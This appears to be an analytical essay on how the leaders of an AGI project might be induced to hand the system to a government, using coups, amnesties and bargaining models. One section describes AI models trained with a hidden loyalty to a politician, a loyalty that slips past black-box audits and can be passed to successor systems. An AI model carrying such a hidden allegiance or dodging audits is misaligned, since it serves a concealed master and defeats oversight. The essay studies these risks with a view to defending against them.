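An engineer who made a hidden copy for her employer could tell the government about it, and a promise of immunity might encourage her to. That safeguard weakens as AI systems take over computer administration, since a leader could then have the copy made without any other human knowing.

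Someone outside the project could also have made the copy. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND Corporation finding that, without government help, AI developers may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their weights. A project could therefore hand over everything honestly and still be unable to promise that nobody else had its AGI.

### A handover to a system with another master

A leader might not need to keep a copy of the AGI if the one he handed over still served him. He could arrange this by giving it a secret loyalty to him, as a developer might do with an army's weapons. Forethought compares such a system to a spy.

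A secret loyalty could also outlast the system that first had it. In Forethought's example, a chief executive orders his AI workforce to make the next generation of systems loyal to him, and that generation makes its successors loyal to him too. A new holder that used the AGI to build its replacement could therefore end up with another disloyal system.

Audits have so far been poor at finding these loyalties from the outside. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained small open models to favour one politician by encouraging users towards extreme acts on his behalf, but only when a user already showed certain extreme views. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of test conversations where the user showed those views. It appeared in no more than one in 40 similar conversations where the user did not, so ordinary users would have seen a normal assistant.

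Lamerton and Roger then tried several ways to detect the loyalty without looking inside the models. Auditors who did not know which politician the models served found nothing, even when they knew what triggered the behaviour. When they knew the politician's name, their best technique succeeded in 17% of attempts on one model, and many techniques still failed every time.

Checking the training data worked better. A separate AI model was asked to rate samples of the data for suspicious content, and it picked out the planted examples even when they were a small part of the data. It became less precise as the planted share fell, so an auditor would have had to sort through more harmless examples that it had flagged.

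These results come from models far smaller than a leading system, and they involve a violent loyalty that someone reading the data could recognise. A project's leaders could choose a subtler one, such as a slight bias in legal advice during a constitutional crisis. But a government that had received the weights could examine the model's internal workings. Lamerton and Roger describe earlier research in which such examination revealed hidden objectives that direct questioning had missed.

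Forethought recommends that auditors examine the model, its training data and the code that trained it. It expects detection to be hardest when the project is technologically far ahead of the auditors, as it usually would be after an AGI handover. The project might also give them a cleaned version of its data.

The recipient could guard against this by training a new model itself on data it had checked. That would cost as much as a large training run and require people who knew how to do it, ideally with no ties to the old leaders. Using the AGI to do the work would not help much, because the recipient would be relying on the system it was trying to check. So a government that had learned to run a handed-over AGI without its makers would still, for a long time, need independent experts of its own before it could trust the system.

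### What could be checked instead

Computers are easier to check than weights, and a secret copy of the weights is of little use without computers to run it. Raj reports that in August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its busiest internal platform. A former leader with one-hundredth of the computers needed for that could run about 300 such agents. A large data centre needs a lot of land and electricity, so a government could probably find one big enough to compete with its own.

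A handover could therefore include the project's data centres and a count of its chips, with limits on how many the departing leaders could buy or rent. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a centralised AGI project develop verification technology from the start, including controls built into the chips. Such controls might let an inspector learn how a chip was being used without seeing everything on it. The technology would have to be ready and installed in most of the relevant chips before anybody relied on it.

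Controlling computers would make a comeback harder but not impossible. Three hundred AGI agents could do serious harm if they were good at hacking, and they might break into other people's data centres to get more computing power. Better methods may also let the same copy run on fewer chips each year. The government would be safest if its own system kept improving, so that an old copy lost most of its military value, but an arms race against a copy that may not exist could be expensive and dangerous.

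Countries could also divide the weights among themselves so that none could run the system alone. This would protect the new holders from one another, but a complete copy made before the division would still work.

### South Africa's destruction of its bombs

Rulers who are about to lose power can destroy a capability instead of passing it on. South Africa's white-minority government had secretly built six nuclear weapons and started a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction soon after he took office in 1989, and workers dismantled them in 1990 and 1991. De Klerk told parliament about them only in March 1993, a year before the first election open to all races.

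Workers melted down the bombs' enriched uranium for storage and destroyed the important non-nuclear parts, and officials shredded the design documents. South Africa kept the uranium, which went under international inspection after the country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991.

The International Atomic Energy Agency did not see South Africa take its weapons apart. Its inspectors compared the enrichment plant's old operating records with the uranium in store, visited the sites where the bombs had been made, and watched workers make two underground test shafts unusable. They found no sign that the government was hiding material. The government helped them a great deal by letting them ask to see almost any site and talk to people who had worked there.

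No inspection could show that every drawing had been destroyed, because anyone might have kept a photocopy. The programme's former staff also remembered their work. In 2004 police found parts of a uranium enrichment plant meant for Libya at an engineering works south of Johannesburg, and the men later convicted had once supplied South Africa's own enrichment programme. Enrichment is only one part of making a bomb, but the case shows that people who helped to produce weapons can go on doing similar work after the weapons are destroyed.

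Weapons designers' knowledge does fade with time. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that lasting disarmament means dismantling the whole network of materials, skills and institutions around the weapons, and letting tacit knowledge erode. As designers retire without training successors, rebuilding the programme becomes slower and easier to notice. By contrast, a copy of an AI model's weights made on the day of the handover could still do the same research 20 years later, if anyone had suitable computers for it.

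De Klerk said that South Africa no longer faced the threats that had led it to build nuclear bombs. Critics suspected that his government dismantled them partly to keep them from a government led by the African National Congress. AGI project leaders might likewise prefer to delete their system if they thought the elected government would use it badly. Deletion would not hand the system over to anyone, and it would deprive everyone of the system's benefits while leaving rivals free to build another.

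The new government would also have less evidence than the inspectors in South Africa, who could measure the country's uranium. An empty server would not rule out copies of the model's weights elsewhere. To be confident that the project had given up its AGI, the government would need control of the project's computers, as it would after a handover.

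## Keeping some power after leaving: vetoes, budgets and reserved posts

Opponents who cannot force rulers out can try to make leaving more attractive by letting them keep reserved powers. These are seats, vetoes, ministries or budgets that the old rulers still control after an elected government takes over. Under Honduras's 1957 constitution, for example, the army chose its own chief and could keep parts of its budget from the president's scrutiny. An AGI project might similarly ask for a veto over how the new holder used the system, or for the posts that run it.

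Such an offer is worth little if the new government can withdraw it. Geddes considers this the basic problem for a departing dictatorship. Rulers usually cannot enforce the agreements they make during a transition, because they lose much of their bargaining power as soon as they leave office. The same commitment problem makes soldiers doubt a new democracy's promises of future pay.

An army can enforce a deal if it can credibly threaten violence. In Geddes's view, the threat's credibility depends on the army's condition at the time, and hardly at all on what the two sides signed. Former ruling parties are less able to enforce a deal because they can rely only on popular support.

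### What a promise is worth

Some invented numbers illustrate the problem. Suppose that ruling is worth 60 to a group of officers. If they left and later attempted a coup, they would succeed half the time, and the attempt would cost them 20. Their coup value is then

0.5 × 60 − 20 = 10

The civilians promise the officers 70 to leave, which they can afford because democracy would bring in foreign aid. Once in office, the civilians can cut the payment to just over 10, and the officers will accept this because a coup would be worth no more. The officers expect the cut, so they stay in power, which is worth 60 to them.

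Now suppose the officers would keep mines and companies that already bring them 70, and the new government could take these only by fighting a war that cost more than they were worth. The government would leave the mines and companies alone. The officers would be better off out of office, and they would not have to trust anyone's promise.

### Constitutions written by the old regime

Many departing rulers have still relied on written guarantees. *A Theory of Elite-Initiated Democratization, Illustrated With the Case of Myanmar* (Fearon and Francois, 2026) reports that 39 of the 80 democratic transitions since 1945 ran under a constitution from the old regime. The count comes from data by the political scientists Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo, who include any constitution created under a dictatorship, so some of these constitutions may not have been written with a departing ruler in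 mind.

Other outgoing rulers plainly meant to keep some power. General Pinochet's constitution in Chile made members of his regime senators for life, tilted the electoral system in their favour and let the army choose the head of the armed forces. South Africa's white-minority government negotiated its own protections before the 1994 election. According to Albertus and Menaldo's *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy*, its party kept a place in a shared government for five years. White citizens in some provinces gained a veto over local policies that affected them, and soldiers, police and civil servants kept their jobs.

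Rulers whose constitution stays in force after they leave tend to fare better. Albertus and Menaldo (2014), in *Dealing with Dictators*, examined what happened to the last ruler before each of 113 transitions between 1875 and 2004. Within a year of leaving office, 5 of the 54 rulers whose constitution stayed in force (9%), including Slobodan Milošević, had suffered exile, prison or death, compared with 14 of the other 59 (24%).

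The one-year limit leaves out later punishment. Chun Doo-hwan of South Korea counts as unpunished because he was still free a year after he stepped down in 1988. But Geddes notes that Korea later punished its former military rulers more severely than most countries punished rulers who had left in a weaker position.

A dictator strong enough to impose a constitution may also be strong enough to protect himself without it, so the constitution may not be what protected these rulers. Albertus and Menaldo tried to separate the two effects by using only the variation in inherited constitutions predicted by how long the country had had an organised state and whether the dictatorship's legislature had real power over the executive. Inherited constitutions were still linked to lighter punishment. They point out that Ferdinand Marcos was a powerful ruler who left no such constitution and went into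 exile, while the much weaker B. J. Habibie of Indonesia left one and went unpunished. But their method fails if a legislature with real power protects former rulers in some other way, for instance because their allies still sit in it.

Albertus and Menaldo give several reasons why a democracy might keep a constitution that it dislikes:

- Its opponents may find it hard to form a coalition large enough to change it.
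- The army and other members of the old elite can all see when the government breaks it, which helps them to resist together.
- A government that ignores some clauses may weaken respect for its other laws.

Geddes doubts that such arrangements last. Where democracy survived, rules that excluded certain groups usually lapsed, and dictators locked in their policies only where many citizens benefited from them. Even Pinochet's arrangements depended on about a third of Chilean voters continuing to favour conservative parties.

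### Why a veto fails and an income can hold

Fearon and Francois go further than Geddes and give constitutions no power of their own to restrain a new government. Their model has two players, the military and the opposition, who divide a sum of 1 in each period. Under dictatorship the military takes everything, but in each period there is a risk that a revolution removes it for good and destroys part of the economy. If *S* is the chance that the military survives a period in power, and *δ* is the weight it gives to the next period compared with the present one, staying in power is worth

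V = S / (1 − δS)

If the military gives up office completely, the new government decides how much to pay it in each period, and the military can accept or attempt a coup. Its chance of retaking power is only *p* times its chance of keeping power when it ruled, where *p* is less than 1. If staying in power is worth *V*, a coup is therefore worth *pV*, and the government pays exactly that much. Since *pV* is less than *V*, the military never leaves, even if *p* is 0.99 and never falls further.

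A written veto does not change this. The government can declare the constitution illegitimate, or work around it in steps that are each too small to provoke a coup. Fearon and Francois think earlier work was wrong to treat a breach as all or nothing, because an army can deter a flagrant breach much more easily than a gradual one.

In the second version of the model, the military leaves with direct control of part of the income. The government can pass laws about that income but can't collect it without a fight. The government, rather than the military, now has to start the conflict if it wants to change the terms. The military can keep any share up to the point where the government would rather fight.

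The table shows this for one set of invented values: *δ* is 0.9, *S* is 0.95, *p* stays at 0.9, and a revolution halves the economy.

| What the military does | Value to the military |
|---|---|
| Stays in power | 6.55 |
| Leaves and depends on payments from the government | 5.90 |
| Leaves with direct control of 72% of the income | 7.22 |

A deal is possible because the two sides together have more to divide under democracy. The total is 10 under democracy, but they can expect only about 8.3 under dictatorship because a revolution may destroy part of the economy.

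Foreign aid, trade and investment increase the total further if they depend on democracy. But they affect the military's decision only when it keeps an income of its own. Otherwise the new government takes the whole gain. The military would lose the foreign money if it staged a coup, so it can't use that money to bargain.

The military must also remain strong. With the values in the table, it leaves only if *p* is at least 0.82, because a government likely to win a fight would let it keep too little to live on. If foreign rewards add a fifth to the total, the minimum *p* falls to 0.68.

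### How the bargain wears out

A military's ability to stage a coup usually declines after it leaves office. Civilians promote officers with fewer ties to the old regime, and citizens get used to choosing their government. Fearon and Francois model this as a fixed chance in each period that the coup threat disappears. Once it does, the government can take the remaining income, and democracy is secure.

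Officers may accept that risk if the loss is likely to be far off. With the table's values, they would leave if the chance of loss was below about 6% per period, or about 9% with the foreign rewards. This may explain why guarantees that seemed important during a transition have often lapsed later without a crisis.

A sudden loss that the officers can see coming is more dangerous. If they learn that they will soon be unable to threaten a coup, they attempt one while they still can, because a poor chance of success is better than none. The government might prevent it with a large immediate payment. In the model, it cannot just promise to keep paying, because it would have no reason to do so once the threat had gone.

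### Myanmar from 2008 to 2021

The history of Myanmar's 2008 constitution fits the model closely. The ruling officers had it approved in a stage-managed referendum. The constitution gave them a quarter of the seats in parliament, enough to block any amendment, and control of the ministries of defence, home affairs and border affairs. It also barred the opposition leader, Aung San Suu Kyi, from the presidency because her children were foreign citizens.

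No uprising was forcing the officers out. They wanted an end to sanctions, faster growth and less dependence on China, and may also have feared a future revolt. But foreign governments did not accept the 2010 election as a transition, because Suu Kyi's party, the National League for Democracy (NLD), boycotted it. In 2012 the NLD won 43 of the 45 seats it was allowed to contest. Western countries began to lift sanctions, and aid and investment rose steeply.

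The NLD won three-quarters of the elected seats in 2015 but could not amend the constitution, so it used its majority to create the post of State Counsellor, above the president, and gave it to Suu Kyi. The officers signalled that a coup was possible, then accepted the change. Their veto over amendments did not protect the rule they probably cared about most.

They were better protected by what they controlled directly. Fearon and Francois identify three main sources of income and influence:

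- Officials under the military's home ministry ran the country's day-to-day administration, so the officers could obstruct policies they disliked.
- Military-connected businesses dominated the jade trade in areas of armed conflict. The campaign group Global Witness put jade production in 2014 at $31 billion, about half of official GDP, though that estimate may be too high.
- Officers' families and friends controlled two large conglomerates. From the early 1990s, major foreign investors had to form joint ventures with military firms.

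The NLD could pass a law on jade mining, but only soldiers could enforce it in the mining areas, and they answered to the generals. The party mostly kept within the constitution. It proposed 114 amendments in January 2020, but the military's votes in parliament blocked them.

The NLD did even better in the November 2020 election, winning seats in areas where many voters were soldiers. On 1 February 2021 the military arrested Suu Kyi and took power. Fearon and Francois suggest that the result was the kind of signal their model describes, because the generals learned from it that they could not win elections or count on their own troops' votes. Suu Kyi's economic advisers were also planning reforms that would have reduced the army's hold on business.

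This reading is plausible, but Fearon and Francois built the model with Myanmar in mind, so the fit is not an independent test. The generals are secretive, and their commander, Min Aung Hlaing, reportedly wanted to be head of state. Foreign rewards may also have mattered less by then, since the country had already lost Western support over the army's 2017 attacks on the Rohingya minority. The coup led to a civil war, and by the winter of 2025–26 the regime controlled less than half the country. Rulers who overestimate their chances may attempt a coup that leaves them worse off.

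### What an AGI project could still enforce

An AGI project that gave up its weights, computers and methods could not retake power, so the new government could break any promise to it without fearing retaliation.

The government might keep its promises anyway. Companies sell property to governments without an army to enforce the deal, because courts in established democracies often make officials honour contracts. The model leaves out such courts, which makes sense for a country emerging from dictatorship but is too pessimistic for a company in a working democracy. But a government with sole control of AGI might soon be strong enough to ignore its courts, and the project's leaders would have to consider that before agreeing to anything.

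They could protect themselves by keeping a working copy. On the scale used for the officers, suppose that power is worth 60 to them and that with the copy they would have a 95% chance of retaking it at a cost of 5. Their coup value would be

0.95 × 60 − 5 = 52

The elected government would then rule only with the project's permission, because it would have to keep the leaders at least that satisfied to stay in office. Yet even with a copy, the leaders would have no reason to leave, because they would still prefer the 60 they already had to a payment of 52.

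Officers fall between these extremes because they cannot stage a coup alone. The leaders of an AGI project would need some other limit on their power, strong enough to protect the public but not so strong that the new government could take everything from them.

### Equity, votes, posts and limited computing

Equity is the most familiar option. The project's leaders could own shares in a company that sold the AGI's services, but a share is a legal claim that a government can tax, dilute or cancel. The shares would be safer if millions of citizens also held them, because cancelling them would then cost many voters money, but a government could still write a law that applied only to the leaders.

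A minority vote on the body that controls the AGI has the same weakness as the army's veto in Myanmar, because the other members could move important decisions to a new body where the project had no vote. A technical veto would be harder to get around. If the project held one part of the divided weights, for example, nobody could run the system without that part. But the public would then rely on the project not to switch the system off, and the new holder would have a strong reason to train a replacement that could run without the project's consent.

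Posts might protect the project better than votes while the AI still needed its makers. Engineers who ran the system for the new holder could delay instructions they opposed, much as Myanmar's administrators could. But this protection, like a threat to resign, would fade as AI took over their work, so it could support only a temporary arrangement.

The project could also keep a limited number of computers and earn money by running a copy of the AGI on them. This is the closest parallel to the officers' jade mines. Suppose the leaders would lose 20 by attempting a coup, whether or not it succeeded, and gain 60 if it did. They would then benefit from an attempt only if its chance of success was above one in three. Inspectors would have to limit the project's computing capacity to keep the chance below that. They might misjudge the safe limit, which would fall as the AGI came to need fewer chips.

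Such a small project would also have trouble keeping its income. The jade was hard to seize because armed men controlled the area, whereas police could probably occupy a data centre with little resistance. The project could put its computers in another country, so that seizing them would mean a dispute with that country's government. But the project would then depend on that government, which might want the AGI for itself.

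In the model, departing rulers can keep a large income by force only if they remain a serious threat, so there seems to be little room between keeping too much power and keeping too little. A project could avoid this problem if something else protected its income, such as scarce skills or a foreign host, but neither seems likely to last.

A settlement would also be harder to reach and keep because the project's copy would protect its leaders less as the new government's system improved. If progress was fast, the leaders might expect to lose their protection within months and refuse to leave. If they had already left, an announcement that the government was about to deploy a far better system could prompt them to strike first, as the 2020 election prompted Myanmar's military to do.

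### Whether foreign rewards would matter

Foreign governments could offer an AGI project money, trade and recognition in return for a handover. The money would influence the project's leaders only if some of it reached them in a form the new holder could not take away, such as an account or a business abroad. Fearon and Francois add that donors must make their support strictly conditional on continued respect for the deal.

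The size of the reward matters too. Suppose that nobody could overthrow the project and that it already controlled nearly all production. If everything foreigners could offer added only 1% to the total, the condition in the model would become

p ≥ 1 / 1.01, or about 0.99

The leaders would have to be almost as good at retaking power as they were at holding it, which would make the handover nearly meaningless. With no foreign reward, they would never leave, because there would be no waste to eliminate and so no gain to share. Myanmar's generals were in a different position because their country was poor and isolated, and foreigners had a lot to offer.

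Other countries might still be able to offer the project things besides chips that it could not produce itself. If they could attack its data centres, its leaders would see some value in a credible promise of peace, though those countries would also have a commitment problem. The leaders of a government's project might also value recognition and alliances for their country, but would probably care less about these if they no longer answered to its voters.

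## Immunity, money and personal safety for those who leave

Even if a deal protects the army or the company, the person at the top may have personal reasons to refuse it. Once he gives up office, he no longer controls the police, the prosecutors or his own bodyguards. His successor may put him on trial, take his money or kill him. A ruler who expects this may stay in office long after he has tired of governing.

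### Why an elected successor is safer

In *Living by the Sword and Dying by the Sword?* the political scientist Alexandre Debs argues that this fear can push military dictators towards democracy. He looked at what happened to dictators who lost office between 1946 and 2004. The table gives his counts as reported in Chicago Policy Review's *What Makes Military Dictators Transition Out of Dictatorships?*

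| | Killed after another dictator took over | Killed after a transition to democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Military dictators | 28 of 203 (14%) | 0 of 51 |
| Other dictators | 21 of 275 (8%) | 0 of 45 |

If elected governments killed former military dictators as often as new dictators do, we would expect them to have killed about seven of the 51. The chance of their killing none would be roughly 1 in 2,000, so luck is a poor explanation for why none were killed.

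The type of successor may not explain the whole difference, though. Rulers who make way for a democracy have often negotiated their exit, and their opponents might have spared them anyway. The zeros also depend on who counts as the successor. Albertus and Menaldo list Nicolae Ceaușescu as the last ruler before Romania's democracy, and a firing squad shot him in December 1989, months before the first free election. Debs presumably leaves him out of the last column because nobody had elected the men who had him shot.

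Debs explains the pattern with a three-step model of one leader and several rival factions (Debs 2010). First, the leader decides whether to democratise. The players then decide whether he leaves office and, if he does, whether to kill him. Finally, the survivors divide a fixed sum of money. A general who is good at using force could use it later to take a bigger share, and nobody would believe his promise not to. Killing him removes that danger, so the better he is at using force, the more likely he is to be killed when he loses power.

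Elections make a general's skill at using force less dangerous. The winners hold office because people voted for them, so he would face broad public opposition if he tried to force his way back. An elected leader who had him killed would also lose support. A military dictator therefore gains more safety from democracy than a civilian one does. One of Debs's examples is General Gregorio Álvarez, the last military president of Uruguay.

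### Three amnesties and how long they lasted

Officers in Chile, Argentina and Uruguay also wanted to stay out of prison, and all three countries passed laws to protect them.

Pinochet's government decreed its amnesty in 1978. It covered crimes committed between the coup of September 1973 and March 1978, the period in which the regime killed most of its victims. Chilean judges went on applying it for years after he left the presidency in 1990. In October 1998 British police arrested him in London on a Spanish judge's warrant. At about the same time, Chile's courts began to accept a new argument that if a prisoner had disappeared and nobody had found the body, the kidnapping was still going on, so an amnesty that stopped in 1978 could not cover it. Judges later imprisoned Manuel Contreras, the former head of Pinochet's security service. Pinochet was facing charges when he died in 2006 but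 was never convicted.

Argentina's officers had much less bargaining power because they had just lost the Falklands War. General Reynaldo Bignone's government decreed an amnesty in September 1983, a few weeks before the election, and the new Congress annulled it that December. Bignone was in prison within a year. In 1985 a court convicted five former members of the juntas and sentenced two of them, Jorge Videla and Emilio Massera, to life. President Carlos Menem pardoned them in 1990, but judges later threw out the pardons, and Videla died in prison in 2013.

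In Uruguay an elected parliament passed the law in December 1986, after the army made clear that officers would ignore court summonses. Voters kept it in a 1989 referendum, and an attempt to annul it by popular vote failed in 2009. But the law let the president decide which cases it covered, and from 2005 a left-wing government allowed more of them to go ahead. A court sentenced Álvarez to 25 years in 2009, and he died a prisoner in 2016, at 91.

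The weakest army's protection was the shortest, while the other two amnesties held as long as officers could still frighten a government and weakened as the threat of a coup faded. Álvarez's case also limits Debs's argument, because he kept his life and stayed free for more than 20 years under democracy but still ended up in prison.

A promise that lasts 20 years may be enough for an elderly general. Albertus and Menaldo report that the former rulers in their data lived for about 16 years on average after losing office. A project leader who gave up AGI at 45 might need a promise to last 40 years, under governments led by people who are now at school. Albertus and Menaldo point out that politicians who took no part in the original bargain have even less reason to keep it than those who made it.

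### Whether the threat of trial keeps rulers in office

Rulers could also once retire abroad, as Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines did in Hawaii and Idi Amin did in a villa in Saudi Arabia. Krcmaric (2018), in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, calls this kind of exile a "golden parachute" and argues that international justice has made it unsafe for rulers who presided over mass atrocities. Before 1998, these rulers went into exile about as often as others. Since 1998, when Pinochet was arrested and the treaty creating the International Criminal Court was adopted, they have been about six times less likely than other rulers to go into exile.

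Krcmaric cites Bashar al-Assad of Syria as one example of a ruler clinging to power. Assad did eventually flee to Moscow in December 2024, but only as rebels were taking his capital. Exile is evidently still possible for a ruler with a powerful friend outside the court's reach. Krcmaric's result is also about where rulers go, and a ruler who avoids exile might still step down and stay at home.

Escribà-Folch and Wright (2015) test this more directly in *Human Rights Prosecutions and Autocratic Survival*. They could not observe how much each dictator feared a trial, so they looked at whether neighbouring countries were prosecuting their own former officials. Personalist dictatorships were less likely to democratise when their neighbours did this, but other dictatorships were not.

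The difference probably lies in what else protects the ruler. In an earlier account of the work, *Do Human Rights Prosecutions Deter Dictators From Leaving Power?*, Escriba-Folch and Wright (2011) note that personalist rulers usually have neither a strong party nor a threatening army to protect them once they are out. They also found no link between neighbours' trials and the chance of one dictatorship replacing another, which makes sense if democracies hold most of the trials. A strongman who leaves power therefore risks being killed by another dictator or prosecuted by a democracy.

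Abandoning trials could also lead to more atrocities, since Krcmaric expects the same threat that keeps guilty rulers in office to deter others from committing them. The wider evidence does not settle which effect is larger. *Behind Bars and Bargains* (Dancy, Marchesi and colleagues, 2019) describes findings on the consequences of trials, amnesties and similar measures as mixed.

The studies suggest that fear of prosecution would matter most in an AGI project if the chief executive had escaped his board's control and then committed serious crimes. A leader whose colleagues could still restrain him would have fewer crimes to answer for and more people with an interest in protecting him.

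### What project leaders could be charged with

Immunity would be worth little to the leaders of a lawful AGI project because building AGI is not a crime in itself. They might have misled investors, broken export controls or failed to prevent harm caused by their system, but companies usually settle such cases with money. In the United States, the Constitution also forbids punishing people for acts that were legal when they did them, so a later government could not make their past work a crime.

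Leaders who had used AGI to seize power, by contrast, could face charges of seditious conspiracy, hacking, or murder if anyone died, depending on what they did. The International Criminal Court could become involved if they had committed war crimes or crimes against humanity. The court has no general power to try people for staging a coup, so a bloodless takeover of their own country would probably fall outside its jurisdiction.

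An American president could pardon the federal crimes. A pardon would be harder to undo than Argentina's decree, but it would not cover state crimes, later offences or charges in other countries. Pinochet's arrest shows how much foreign charges can matter to someone who wants to travel.

But while the leaders held power, no court could try them. *Autocratic Consent to International Law* (Hashimoto 2019) argues that some autocrats have accepted the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction because they can obstruct any case against themselves, while the threat of prosecution may deter rivals from plotting to remove them. Such a ruler needs an amnesty only when he leaves power.

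Some invented numbers show when an amnesty would change his decision. Let *V* be the value of staying in power, *W* the value of a safe life out of office, *q* the chance of punishment and *P* the harm it would do him. He leaves only if

W − qP > V

Suppose a general values power at 60 and a safe retirement at 70, but expects a 50% chance of a punishment that would reduce that value by 40. Leaving is then worth 70 − 20 = 50 to him, so he stays. An amnesty he believed in would raise this to 70, and he would leave. Now suppose a project leader values power at 100 and a safe retirement at 70. Even with a perfect amnesty, leaving would be worth 30 less to him than power, so he would stay.

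Immunity can remove a leader's fear of giving up power, but it doesn't give them a reason to want to. It would work on a leader who had come to regret seizing power and was holding on only out of fear. Such leaders may exist, but it would be unwise to count on an AGI project having one.

### Money and reputation

Economists often assume that the value of extra money to a person depends on how large the sum is relative to what they already have. On that assumption, $10 billion would matter as much to a leader with $200 billion as $50,000 would to an engineer with $1 million. If the project controlled most of the world's production, its leader could already have nearly anything money can buy.

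Money could still matter earlier, when a leader's fortune was mostly shares in the company. A handover might make those shares worthless, which would give him good reason to resist it. The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, so a US company's handover to its government might come with a large payment. But nobody knows how to price a share in AGI. A fair price for a business with strong competitors would look absurdly low to someone who expected to own most of the economy. Even full compensation would only make up for the financial loss, which wouldn't be enough for a leader who also wants power.

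Reputation has some advantages over money. A project can't manufacture the kind that comes from people who are free to think badly of its leader. A new government can't easily confiscate it either, so the leader would not have to rely on a promise. General Olusegun Obasanjo handed Nigeria to an elected government in 1979 and became an internationally respected statesman. A later military ruler, Sani Abacha, imprisoned him, but after Abacha died Nigerians elected Obasanjo president in 1999. Obasanjo's career also fits Debs's argument, since the danger to him came from another dictator.

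It is hard to say how much such rewards matter. Obasanjo is one case, and we remember him partly because his path was unusual. An AGI project's leader might expect people to admire him more for ending diseases with the system than for handing it over. If he believed his successors would misuse it, he could even think it honourable to keep control. Concern for his reputation would move him towards a handover only if the people whose opinion he valued wanted one.

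### People who could build it again

Debs's argument about violence might also apply to technical skill. A former project leader who knew how to rebuild the system, or who might have hidden a copy, could look dangerous to his successors. He couldn't prove he was harmless, and he would know this before he left.

We can write the successor's reasoning in the same rough way. Let *p* be the chance that the former leader comes back with a working AGI, *L* the loss to the successor if he does, and *c* the cost of locking him up or killing him. The successor is tempted to act if

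pL > c

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an elected government faces a 2% risk that a retired general will return to power, and that it would lose 100 if he did. It would lose 20 through protests and lost votes if it imprisoned him without cause. The expected loss from his return is only 2, so the government leaves him alone. If a former AGI leader's return could mean a loss of 10,000, the expected loss is 100 even at a 1% risk, and the government has a reason to imprison him. He could therefore be in danger even if almost nobody expected him to try anything.

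Democracy would give a former AGI project leader only part of the protection it gives a former general. Elections make a general's expertise less useful for winning office, but they don't make AGI less powerful. Courts, newspapers and voters would still object if the government mistreated the former project leader, so a democracy would be more likely to watch him, ban him from working with large computers and restrict his travel than to kill him. A dictator, or the leaders of a rival project that had taken over, would have fewer scruples.

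Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work, confessed on television in February 2004 to passing nuclear technology to other countries. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day but then kept him under house arrest for five years. The house arrest dealt with what Khan might do or say next, which the pardon did not cover. The leader of an AGI project could reasonably expect similar treatment, and so might prefer to stay in charge.

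A leader who had never been closely involved in the technical work would look less threatening. Albertus and Menaldo found that transitional rulers, who held office for less than a year with the stated aim of arranging an election, were less likely than other rulers to be punished. A project's board could appoint someone new to carry out the handover. That person would have little to fear, but the previous leader would still have to be persuaded to step aside.

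### What would still work on staff

Geddes and colleagues note that a dictator has more to fear from leaving power than his fellow officers do. This difference would probably be larger between an AGI project's leader and its staff, because most engineers would have no crimes to answer for and no prospect of ruling.

Money would go much further with the project's employees. A government could offer 1,000 of them $10 million each for $10 billion, or 1% of the cost that Forethought projects for the largest training run. Some employees would already be richer than that, but many would not. The government could also buy out their shares so that a handover did not wipe out their savings.

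Employees would also need legal protection, mostly from the company. An engineer who helps officials find the model weights may be breaking a confidentiality agreement, and the company could sue her. A law that cancelled such agreements for disclosures to the government would remove that risk. If the leaders had ordered something criminal, prosecutors could offer immunity to the first employee to report it, as American competition authorities do with companies in a price-fixing cartel. Each employee would then have a reason to report it before a colleague did.

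In 1987 Argentina's Congress passed a law excusing most lower-ranking officers, but not their commanders, on the ground that they had obeyed orders. Congress annulled the law in 2003, and the Supreme Court struck it down in 2005. An AGI project's engineers would have a better chance of keeping their protection, because the officers had tortured and killed people, while most engineers would have done nothing that later voters wanted to punish.

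One engineer's tacit knowledge usually covers only part of the system, and she has no data centre of her own, so she is less dangerous than she might seem. Employing her would cost a government less than guarding her. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up a centre in Moscow that paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. The income gave the scientists a reason not to sell their skills abroad, without anyone having to detain them.

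## Terms agreed before the project succeeds

Uruguay's officers had ruled for 11 years when they signed the Naval Club Pact. They could still negotiate terms that late because they and their opponents could still hurt each other. An AGI project that had already won might not fear or need anyone else, so other people would have little to bargain with. They will probably have to settle any terms while several projects could still win and all of them still need outside help.

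### Why rivals might agree early

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the decisions that very fast AI progress would force on people, describes the period before anyone has won as a "veil of ignorance". The United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it built superintelligence first. The paper argues that each would prefer a guaranteed 20% of later power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. Once one of them has won, it no longer has that reason to share.

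The argument depends on each extra share of power mattering less than the one before. As an illustration that is not in the paper, suppose that the value of a share of power is its square root. A certain 20% is then worth √0.20, or about 0.45, while a 20% chance of everything is worth 0.20 × 1 = 0.20. A party that values power in proportion to its share gets 0.20 either way and has no reason to sign. A party that cares only about total control would prefer the gamble.

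The square root is a mild assumption about how much people dislike risking money. Economists measure this dislike with an index that is 0 for someone who values wealth in proportion to its amount and 0.5 for someone who values it by its square root. The paper notes that most people's index for wealth is above 1 and that US government guidelines use 1.4. But people may feel differently about risking power, and someone who has fought to lead an AGI project may be unusually willing to gamble for power.

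Under the same formula, a party whose chance of winning is *p* will accept any guaranteed share larger than *p*². The table applies this to two rivals, assuming that one or the other is certain to win.

| Front-runner's chance of winning | Least the front-runner accepts | Least the rival accepts | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 95% | about 90% | 0.25% | 9.5% |
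| 100% | 100% | 0% | nothing |

So a deal becomes harder to reach as one side pulls ahead, and impossible before anyone has seized power. The same thing can happen inside a country. Almost every American might now support rules to stop a small group from taking over the government, but anyone who comes to expect to win will have more reason to resist those rules.

An early promise to share could also make the race less dangerous. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models rivals deciding when to deploy an AGI that might be misaligned. If the winner takes everything, each rival deploys early for fear of coming second. Agreeing to split the gains equally removes that fear, so each can wait until the system looks safe enough to be worth deploying. One way to share the gains would be a windfall clause, a promise to distribute exceptional profits from AGI.

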